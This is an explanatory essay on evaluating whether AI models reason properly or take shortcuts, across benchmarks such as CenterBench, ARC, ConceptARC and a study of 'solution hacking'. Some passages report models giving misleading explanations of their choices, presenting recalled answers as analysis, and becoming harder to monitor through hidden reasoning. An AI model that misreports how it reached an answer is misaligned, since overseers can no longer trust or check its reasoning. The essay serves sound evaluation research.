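*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a benchmark of 360 sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half describe likely events. In the other half, meaning conflicts with grammar because each noun has a verb that suits another noun in the sentence. In "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", for example, the train pedals, the airplane whistles and the bicycle taxis.

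A model that failed to follow the grammar and relied on associations with bicycles instead would answer that the bicycle pedaled. Most of the reported results, however, are accuracies. Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without reasoning (DeepSeek-R1 served as the reasoning version of V3). Without reasoning, the three models were about equally accurate on likely and unlikely sentences with one or two nested clauses. With six nested clauses, their accuracy was over 9 percentage points higher on the likely sentences.

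Claude's results at six clauses show where its gap came from.

| Type of question | No reasoning: likely sentences | No reasoning: unlikely sentences | Reasoning: likely sentences | Reasoning: unlikely sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: who did what | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |
| Medium: count the nouns, or follow one link in the chain | 56% | 57% | 84% | 71% |
| Hard: causes and consequences | 18% | 16% | 59% | 61% |

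Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models stop using grammar and rely on meaning as sentences become more complex. The results on the easy questions fit this conclusion well. But Claude without reasoning showed almost no gap on the medium questions, some of which also depend on grammar, such as "What did the entity that was chased do?" If Claude had stopped using grammar, a gap should have appeared there too. Reasoning nearly closed the gap on the easy questions but opened a 13-point gap on the medium ones.

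The two halves of the test also use different nouns and verbs, so the sentences differ in more than how likely the events are. People also reason worse when the content conflicts with what they believe, so a preference for likely meanings wouldn't set models apart from them. Madhusudan and colleagues tested 24 people, but with only one sentence for each combination of type and depth. The participants did better on the likely sentence at some depths and on the unlikely one at another, which could be due to the particular sentences.

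The written reasoning provides more direct evidence. In one case, Gemini had to choose between "orbited" and "cycled around" as the action of a bicycle. The grammar required "orbited", but Gemini chose "cycled around", the answer the shortcut predicts, because that made sense. In another sentence, a teacher reads a mailman his rights, and Gemini answered that nobody in the sentence did so. That answer also suggests trouble with an unlikely event, but the shortcut predicts that Gemini would name someone who normally reads people their rights. Counting both kinds of error across all 9,720 questions would provide better evidence than the accuracy gap.

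### Obscure programming languages

The largest drop is in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both from early 2026), on the same 80 problems in ordinary programming languages and in five obscure ones invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any obscure language was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 when allowed up to five attempts with error messages. In the obscure languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

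Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop to a lack of training data, since public code in these languages is at least 340 times rarer than public Python code. All five languages can express any program that Python can, so the problems are solvable in them. The prompt also included a manual for the language. A programmer who understood the algorithm and read the manual carefully should eventually be able to write the program.

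But the languages are also difficult by design. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. The scores also don't closely follow the amount of available code. Sharma and Chopra counted 125 public projects for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98, yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace. A language's difficulty must therefore matter as well as its rarity.

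Their analysis of GPT-5.4's errors found two kinds of failure. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs followed the language's rules, and the most common problem was a wrong result. The algorithm was often roughly right, but the program moved one step too far in memory or turned the wrong way on Befunge's two-dimensional grid. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs broke the language's rules and never ran. The Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, perhaps a carryover from ordinary programming languages.

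These errors show where GPT-5.4 got stuck, but they don't identify a shortcut behind its perfect score in Python. A model that had memorized Python solutions would fail in Befunge-98, and so would one that understood the algorithms but had never practiced the language. Comparing GPT-5.4 with experienced Python programmers given the same manual and five attempts would show how much of the drop comes from the languages themselves.

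## Can the rule behind a wrong answer be reconstructed?

Counting lures works only if researchers already suspect a particular shortcut. If they don't, they can start from a wrong answer and search for a procedure that would have produced it. Researchers did this with children's arithmetic in the 1970s.

### Faulty subtraction

Suppose a child works out 15,300 − 9,522 and writes 14,222 instead of 5,778. Taking the smaller digit in each column from the larger one, whichever is on top, gives this same wrong answer. From right to left, 0 and 2 give 2, 0 and 2 give 2, 3 and 5 give 2, 5 and 9 give 4, and the 1 has nothing below it, so it stays. The child can subtract single digits and keep the columns in order, but doesn't borrow.

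The example comes from *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* by Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977). They treated such mistakes as "bugs", small faults in an otherwise correct procedure, and wrote a program that split subtraction into steps and stored faulty versions of many of them. To diagnose a child, the program swapped in faulty steps, alone or in combination, until its answers matched the child's. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* reports that a 1978 study by Brown and Burton found a surprisingly large variety of bugs.

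A diagnosis can reveal an ability that a score hides. When a column added up to 10 or more, one student wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. For much of the school year, his teacher had thought his arithmetic was random. In a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. He had worked out which numbers to add, but the teacher saw only the answer and assumed he had trouble with word problems too.

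A proposed bug can easily fit a few answers and still be wrong. Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY, in which a computer played a student with a hidden bug and teachers chose sums for it to solve. One team saw the student answer 13 to 17 + 5. After two more sums, they decided that the student was adding the carried digit back into the same column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. The game then tested them on 21 + 39. By their rule, the answer would be 51, but the student answered 15. Someone who adds up all the digits would answer 13 to 17 + 5 and 15 to 21 + 39. Both rules give 13 for 17 + 5, so the team could only tell them apart with a sum for which the rules give different answers.

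Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, accepted a bug only if it reproduced a student's answers to an entire test, including the digits of the wrong answers. They distinguished bugs from slips, in which a student does something unintended. But according to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed on about half the children they analyzed.

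### Grid puzzles and shared mistakes

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to test abstract reasoning in AI systems. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. Since the puzzle isn't multiple choice, a solver's mistakes aren't limited to wrong answers that the puzzle's author wrote.

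In one puzzle, the rule is to color the odd one out red and every other shape blue. In the first two examples, the odd one out is also the rightmost shape. The most common wrong answer fits the rule "color the rightmost shape red", which works for those two examples but fails on the third. Position coincided with oddness in those first two examples, as it did with shape in the images of stars and moons.

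Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, looked for mistakes that many people share. They gave 75 ARC puzzles to 220 people online. With up to three attempts at each puzzle, people solved on average 80% of the ones they tried. The researchers counted a wrong answer as common if at least five people submitted the same grid on their first attempt. In a puzzle about completing a rotating pattern, 71 people submitted one of three common wrong grids, and 54 submitted the right one.

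Random slips would rarely agree in this way, since even a three-by-three grid with ten colors can take a billion forms. Ahn and colleagues also recorded every change people made while drawing. In the two puzzles they describe in detail, many people who drew a common wrong grid wasted few steps, as did many who got the puzzle right. This suggests they knew what they wanted to draw. A shared mistake is therefore good evidence of a shared cause, but it doesn't identify the cause. People may have followed the same wrong rule, or different rules that happen to give the same grid, and the examples may have made the wrong rule look reasonable.

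### Editing a correct program until it makes the mistake

Writing out the possible bugs by hand would take far too long for hundreds of puzzles. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, had a language model propose them instead. They called the method behavior-conditioned symbolic synthesis, and it has four steps:

1. Take a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The programs use a small language of 160 functions for tasks such as rotating a grid or finding its most common color.
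2. Show a language model (a version of Google's Gemini) the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong grid. Ask it to rewrite a few lines so that the program produces the wrong grid. Collect 15 proposals, with limits of two, four or eight rewritten lines.
3. Delete any lines that no longer affect the result.
4. Run each edited program, and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong grid. For grids of ten or more cells, allow up to two cells to differ.

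The last step prevents the language model from offering a plausible story that doesn't produce the answer.

LeGris and colleagues used answers that more than 1,700 people gave to 800 ARC puzzles. They left out blank grids, copies of grids shown in the puzzle, and answers within two cells of the correct one, which could be misclicks. They also dropped puzzles for which they had no correct program, leaving 6,261 different wrong grids. The method found at least one matching program for 49.1% of the attempts that produced these grids, or 42.7% if every cell had to match.

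For comparison, the researchers tried every one-line change to the correct programs for the 400 puzzles in ARC's training set. These changes produced more than 16 million candidate programs, which reproduced only 25.8% of people's wrong attempts on those puzzles. The language model's edits reproduced 52%. Many of the mistakes therefore required changes to more than one line.

The edited programs were also shorter than the correct ones, by an average of 19.1% for the training puzzles. The method favors short programs, because an edit can make other lines unnecessary but can't add any. LeGris and colleagues measured this bias by running the same procedure with correct grids in place of wrong ones, and those programs were 5.2% shorter. They conclude that people often settle on a rule simpler than the right one. In one puzzle, the solver has to try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern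 to find the one that fits its surroundings. Two common wrong answers match programs that always use the same rotation or reflection, which makes fourteen lines of the correct program unnecessary.

The control removes only part of the bias. The original program already produces the correct grid, so the language model has to break part of the program only when it reproduces a mistake, and that can easily leave other lines with no purpose. A stricter control would have the model write programs that produce wrong grids nobody drew. This would also show how often the method finds a "rule" for a grid that no rule produced.

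Brown and VanLehn raised a similar concern in 1980 about researchers who modeled subtraction bugs by editing a correct procedure. They wrote that such success was "just a tribute to the expressive power" and modularity of the language the researchers used. Brown and VanLehn described their own catalogue of bugs as ad hoc by design, for much the same reason. They wanted a theory that would generate the bugs children have and no absurd ones. They proposed that a child who is missing a step gets stuck and improvises a way to continue. LeGris and colleagues' method has no such theory of where wrong rules come from, but it failed on about half the errors, so its language and edits can't fit just anything.

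### Errors by reasoning models

LeGris and colleagues ran the same analysis on 4,166 wrong grids from two reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at high, medium and low reasoning effort, which changes how much it writes before answering. Each model attempted the 400 training puzzles ten times. The strongest models now solve nearly all such puzzles, so these two are useful mainly because they still make enough mistakes to study.

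| Model and effort | Accuracy | Wrong attempts reproduced | Shortening beyond the control | Program fits some examples | Program fits all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 15 points | 34% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 54% | 15 points | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 59% | 21 points | 20% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 63% | 25 points | 15% | 1% |

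The last two columns are shares of the reproduced errors. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned less, its mistakes matched simpler programs, and those programs explained fewer of the examples. This could be partly because it also failed on easier puzzles at low effort, so LeGris and colleagues repeated the comparison on 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models had gotten wrong at least once. The extra shortening still grew from 19 percentage points at high effort to 29 at low effort.

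The method reproduced a larger share of the errors as accuracy fell, so a high share doesn't show that a model follows sensible rules. At low effort, a third of the reproduced errors matched programs with no recognizable relation to the correct one, compared with about a tenth at high effort. In the human data, programs of this type were on average 46% shorter than the correct ones. Crude answers may be easy to reproduce with crude programs, which would also explain some of the shortening at low effort.

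The most common type of error, for people and models alike, was applying the right operation to the wrong feature, such as coloring a shape by its position instead of its oddness. This type made up 45% of people's reproduced errors and 61% of Qwen's, and it most resembles a shortcut. However, a language model assigned these labels, and it was right about 85% of the time when LeGris and colleagues tested it on faulty programs whose error type they knew.

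Programs that matched the models' errors added arithmetic operations in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people's errors. People more often left out a single drawing or coloring step.

### Is it the rule the solver used?

The method selected each program because it reproduces a wrong grid, so the match alone is weak evidence that the solver followed the program's rule. It found a median of two different programs per human error it could reproduce, and up to twelve.

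To measure the problem, LeGris and colleagues made 148 faulty programs, ran them to get wrong grids and gave only the grids to the method. When the method could edit up to three lines, it found a matching program for all but one grid, but it recovered the original program only about two-thirds of the time.

One planted program was supposed to expand single cells into three-by-three squares of a new color, but left the center cell of each square unchanged. Another program produces the same grid without filling in squares, by coloring only the ring around each cell. The two programs reflect different misunderstandings, and the grid doesn't show which one occurred. Most of the planted errors changed a single line, while people's errors needed nearly three changed lines on average, so the method may recover people's actual rules less often.

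The examples in each puzzle provide another check, because a solver's rule should usually fit at least some of them. For 77% of the human errors that the method reproduced, the matching programs got every example wrong. Some of these people may have found the right rule and then skipped a step when they applied it, which would be a failure of performance and not of competence. In other cases, the method may have found the wrong program. We can't tell which happened from the reproduced grid, because it is the same in both cases.

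A further 21% of the reproduced errors matched programs that fit some of the examples. Of these, 36% fit the first example or the first few, while only 16% fit the last one or last few. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people may work through the examples in order and stop checking too early, although they note that puzzle designers may also put simpler examples first. The language model that proposed the edits also saw the examples in order and could have favored the early ones. But for Qwen's errors the two figures were nearly equal, at 29% and 28%, so such a bias is probably not the whole explanation.

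The remaining 1.7% matched programs that fit every example but produced an answer marked wrong. These answers are arguably as valid as the official ones, because nothing in the puzzle rules them out. Qwen's share was higher, at 7%, but that amounts to about 22 of its roughly 4,000 answers, and accepting them all would raise its score by only half a percentage point. The language model was given the examples and the wrong grid when it wrote these programs, so it could have constructed a rule that the solver never used.

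The search also starts from the correct program and allows only a few edits, so it can find only rules that resemble the correct one. "Color the rightmost shape red" looks like the correct program with one step changed, but a person could reach it without noticing that one shape was the odd one out. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that the person understood the rest of the correct rule. Errors based on an unrelated rule, or on one more complicated than the correct rule, are probably among the half that the method couldn't reproduce.

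LeGris and colleagues had only one test grid per puzzle for each person, so they could not apply Brown and VanLehn's standard of reproducing a whole test. This is easier to fix with AI models, because an experimenter could write new test grids on which the candidate programs produce different outputs, as BUGGY did with 21 + 39, and give them to the model that made the original mistake. If one of the programs correctly predicted the model's next wrong answers cell by cell, that would be much stronger evidence that the model was following that rule.

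## How often do right answers come from the wrong method?

A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column still gets 58 − 23 right, because that problem needs no borrowing. The child would get full marks on a test made up only of such problems. Similarly, LeGris and colleagues' search for faulty rules started from wrong grids, so it could not find a faulty rule that happened to produce the right grid. To learn how often faulty methods give right answers, researchers have to examine the methods behind correct answers too, and count faulty methods separately from wrong answers.

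Evaluators can ask a language model what rule it followed or read the working it wrote. Both can reveal shortcuts that a score doesn't show, though neither is a direct record of how the model reached its answer.

### The rules behind correct grids

ConceptARC is a collection of ARC-style grid puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle depends on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 test grids, three for each of 160 puzzles. The models received the grids as rows of digits, each standing for a color. They had to return the finished grid and state the rule in words, and they could run Python code.

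The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand. OpenAI's o3 got 363 of the 480 grids right, and its rules divide as follows.

| Rule that o3 stated | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | 264 | 11 |
| Another rule that fits the examples | 76 | 61 |
| A rule that does not fit the examples | 23 | 42 |
| Missing or too unclear to judge | 0 | 3 |

o3's grid was right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated a different rule that fit the examples. Those different rules often failed on new grids, as shortcuts do. Someone who looked only at the wrong grids would have found 61 of these cases and missed the 76 in which the grid was right.

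In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a line of cells. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated a different rule: among the colors that appear least often, choose the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fit the examples and gave the right answer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a very similar one. But the code numbers are arbitrary, so the rule could fail if the colors were numbered differently.

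When their grids were correct, o3 and Gemini stated the intended rule about 72% of the time, and Claude did so 80% of the time. People did so 91% of the time, but that figure excludes the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those were the intended rule, the figure for people would fall to 74%, about the same as for the models. That assumption is extreme, but the excluded rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

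People also saw colored pictures, so they could not have used the code numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw digits, but object to earlier claims that high scores on the digit version show humanlike abstract reasoning.

They also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on two other sets of ARC puzzles after replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". On the easier set, its average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65%. This suggests that the model benefited from the digits, perhaps because it used their numerical order, or perhaps only because it had more practice with grids written in digits.

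### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

A model could find the grid one way and state a different rule. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each rule with its grid. The two agreed in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, whether or not the grid was right. Agreement on wrong grids is the more useful evidence, because if a model had recited a plausible rule while using another method, the rule and the wrong grid should often have disagreed. But a model that found the grid first and made up a rule to fit it would also pass this check. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation of the answer.

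The models' rules also changed between runs. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, and a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall share of rules in each category stayed stable, so these shares describe a model's general tendencies better than its approach to a particular puzzle.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by whether they help to predict what a model does next. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected the answers and explanations. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer a slightly changed question, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

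(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

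A poor explanation doesn't prove that the model lacked the right rule. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had models work out hidden rules in text adventures, such as which weapon defeats which guardian. People beat the strongest model by 13% on average at completing the tasks efficiently, but by 30% at stating the rules. Models may therefore be worse at stating a rule than at acting on it, although Zheng and colleagues suspect that some of the models' successes came from biases in the context.

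Researchers can avoid relying on a model's stated rules by giving it more test grids for each puzzle, because a faulty rule is less likely to work on all of them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

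The models didn't necessarily have the wrong rule for all the other puzzles. A model that knows the rule but slips on 5% of grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Some shortcuts would also give the right answers on the extra grids. In one puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, and it picked the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. According to Beger and colleagues, this would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids too, but not on similar puzzles where the bottom shape fills more of its rectangle.

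### Solution hacking

Some researchers have checked models' written working in mathematics and science for mistakes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems in which only 12.5% of right answers from OpenAI's o1 came with fully correct reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers from three small models.

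But a model can also bypass the ability a problem is meant to test without making a mistake in any step. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking. They define a hack as a solution that reaches the right answer but replaces an essential part of the reasoning with a shortcut that experts would not accept. They ask three questions:

1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
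2. Does it bypass the ability in question, instead of using it in an unexpected way?
3. Does the working establish the answer, or only show that one candidate fits some of the conditions?

In one problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fit and stopped. It never calculated the metal content of the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. In a similar problem about another metal, a model derived an equation from the data, tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Both models tested candidates, but Ren and colleagues count only the first solution as a hack.

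A program that looks only for faulty steps is a poor substitute for these questions. When Ren and colleagues tested one on solutions with right answers, it passed 15% of the hacks and flagged 53% of the sound solutions, often for minor errors.

They therefore asked 21 experts with doctorates to judge 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The solutions came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one expert judged each solution. The experts classed 35.2% as hacks, but the researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an automatic check had flagged. After correcting for that, they estimated that about 37% of the three models' solutions in mathematics were hacks, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry.

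### Counting hacks automatically

To cover thousands of solutions, Ren and colleagues had the same three models vote as a panel on whether each solution was a hack. No model voted on its own work. The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time. It caught 63 of 103 hacks (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 sound solutions.

These figures are less impressive than they may seem, because a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the experts 65% of the time. In chemistry the figure would have been 67%, slightly higher than the panel's. Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than the number of sound solutions it wrongly flagged. The rate may not be a lower bound for a model that rarely hacks, since the panel would have more sound solutions to flag by mistake.

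The panel flagged as hacks 2.2% of solutions to textbook and other easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition of a hack requires a right one. Some weaker models, such as GPT-4.1, attempted only the harder problems. When the researchers counted only the strongest version from each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, so difficulty still seems to matter.

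For 11 models on the two harder sets, the panel flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers as reached by an unacceptable method. Ren and colleagues subtract these answers from a model's score to get its derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of problems it answered correctly by an acceptable method.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged as hacks | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
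| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtakes it after the adjustment. Kimi-K3 failed to respond to 7.2% of the problems. If its scores exclude those problems, counting them as failures would lower its adjusted accuracy to about 38.7%, still slightly above GPT-5.5's.

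The reversal also depends on the panel spotting both models' hacks equally well. The experts had not judged any solutions from either model, so this has not been checked directly. An early version of the detector tended to miss recalled answers when the model presented them as analysis, which could favor a model that writes more convincingly.

Gemini's low rate is harder to compare with the others. Because Gemini is on the panel, only two models vote on its solutions, and both must agree to flag one. For GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, two votes out of three are enough.

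Newer models do not always hack less. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions in three model families, using one fixed judge from outside each family. The hacking rate fell from 50% to 37% over three GPT versions and from 21% to 13% over three Gemini versions. In the Claude Opus family, it fell from 50% to 20% over three versions, then rose to 35% with Opus 4.8.

### Is searching for primes a shortcut?

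One hack that Ren and colleagues describe looks like a sound solution. The problem asks which six consecutive primes multiply to a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues object that this replaces the number theory the problem was meant to test, and that the model verified only that its candidate matched the product.

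But a match proves the answer, because every whole number has only one prime factorization. The method would also work on other problems of this kind, since the sixth root of the product always lies between the smallest and largest of the six primes. The model that guessed thallium sulfate, by contrast, could easily be wrong about the next salt. The search therefore passes the third of Ren and colleagues' questions, and whether it is a hack depends on what the problem was meant to test.

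Ren and colleagues say that a solution can count as hacking only if the problem is meant to test a derivation, so the same technique can be legitimate in one problem and a hack in another. When they tried an early version of their check on questions that test factual knowledge, it flagged 75.5% of solutions, even though recalling the answer is the right method for those questions. They recommend using the adjusted score only for benchmarks that test derivations, and checking mixed benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam one subject at a time.

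This reply is consistent, but it limits what the hacking rates can show. The prime problem doesn't forbid a search, and a reader has to infer that its author wanted a different method. The model's solution is good evidence that it can find such primes, but it provides no evidence that the model can do the intended number theory. Treating this solution as the same kind of failure as the thallium guess would be a mistake.

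### Telling models not to take shortcuts

A model that takes a shortcut may still be able to solve the problem properly. Ren and colleagues tested this by giving three models instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let them decline a problem they could not solve rigorously. The strictest version required them to name their method before starting and to mark any steps they had guessed.

With that version, the share of solutions flagged as hacks fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Derivation-adjusted accuracy fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from answers that the panel counted as hacks. Ren and colleagues argue that the adjusted score should have risen when the models could no longer take shortcuts, if they had been able to derive those answers.

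That is reasonable evidence about the hardest problems, but a model may also decline a problem it could have solved. In physics, where few right answers had been hacks, the strictest instructions lowered adjusted accuracy from 26.7% to 20.9%. In competition mathematics, instructions to prove that the answer was the only possible one raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. Evidently, the models had been using shortcuts on some problems they could solve properly.

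All of these judgments rely on the working that models write down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which weakens this kind of evidence.

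## What does it show when two systems fail on the same items?

Comparing two systems' mistakes requires only a record of which questions each system got right. If two systems keep failing on the same questions, they probably have something in common, which could be a method, a misleading cue, a gap in knowledge or a mistake in the answer key.

Two accurate systems agree on most questions by chance, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency, which applies Cohen's kappa to right and wrong answers:

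error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each scores 80% and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. In that case both are wrong on 12% of the questions, three times the 4% expected by chance. The student and the length-picker in the constructed exam also scored 80% each, but they agreed on only about 68 of the 100 questions, so their error consistency was about zero.

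*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple interpretation of error consistency for two systems with equal scores. We would expect a value of 0.5 if the second system copied the first on half of the questions and answered the rest independently.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 image classifiers. The classifiers agreed with one another more than people did about which pictures were hard. Error consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The researchers concluded that people and these classifiers probably used very different strategies.

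They argue that systems with similar strategies must make similar errors, but that similar errors don't prove the strategies are similar. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort a list in different ways but always give the same result. The first claim has an exception, because two students who learned the same method and make only random slips would have an error consistency near zero. That exception probably doesn't apply to the classifiers and people, because errors were consistent within each group, which random slips would not produce.

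### High scores leave little to compare

Error consistency becomes unstable as scores approach 100%. Suppose two models each get 98 of 100 questions right.

| Errors in common | Questions on which they agree | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 96 | −0.02 |
| 1 of 2 | 98 | 0.49 |
| 2 of 2 | 100 | 1 |

One shared error is enough to move the result from no relationship to a fairly strong one. If both models are perfect, the formula divides by zero. If only one is perfect, the result is zero no matter how the other performs.

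A difference in accuracy between two systems also limits how high their error consistency can be. If one system scores 95% and the other 60%, their error consistency can't exceed 0.15, even if the weaker system fails on every question that the stronger one misses. A very capable model's errors may therefore seem unlike people's only because it makes fewer of them.

Klein and colleagues simulated how much the measure varies by chance. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of a difference that earlier research reported between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, with a maximum of 90%. When they reanalyzed results for 52 image models, people were still more consistent with each other than with the models. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking, so there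 was not enough data to tell which of two neighboring models was more humanlike.

### Do different models share their mistakes?

Error consistency also counts two models as agreeing when both miss a question, even if one chose B and the other C. This discards useful evidence, because a shared shortcut should lead both models to the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that compares the probabilities two models give to every option, so different wrong answers count as disagreement. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

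In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same option on questions both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%. Models from the same developer agreed slightly more often, but accurate models shared many errors even when different companies had built them.

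Two models that each picked at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time, but they would agree more often if some options were more tempting than others. If both independently chose wrong options at the rates Liu and colleagues found for their smallest model, they would agree about 40% of the time. Those rates come from different questions, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the options explain some of the overlap.

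Mistakes in the answer key could also explain why accurate models share more errors. If the key is wrong, two good models may both give the true answer and be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this explanation on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions for possible mistakes in the key, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Most of the overlap therefore had another source, such as similar training text or the wording of the questions. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so averaging 30 such estimates would reduce error less than averaging two independent ones.

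The way a test is run can create patterns in a model's errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no clusters of related errors within one model when each answer was sampled independently. Clusters appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a bias toward certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters. Two models biased toward the same letter would fail on many of the same questions even if they didn't lack the same knowledge.

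Models also share failures when they act as agents, choosing one action after another to complete a task. Li, Krishnan and Padman (*Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, 2026) gave models thousands of situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings. Each model chose the next action and separately answered factual questions about the same situation. The researchers focused on cases where a model got every fact right but chose the wrong action.

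Fourteen fast systems made 53,382 errors of this kind, and 56% of those errors occurred in situations where at least seven of the systems failed this way. Shuffling each system's errors among comparable situations would have reduced that share to 16%. All 14 systems failed this way in 141 situations, whereas shuffling would have produced no situations where all 14 failed.

Common ancestry probably explains some of the shared failures. Six of the 14 systems are Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and models built on it, and another three are Google's Gemma 4 models or build on them. But every system failed in the 141 situations, including two systems from other developers. These situations were also hard for OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1, which chose correctly in 40% of them, compared with 88% overall.

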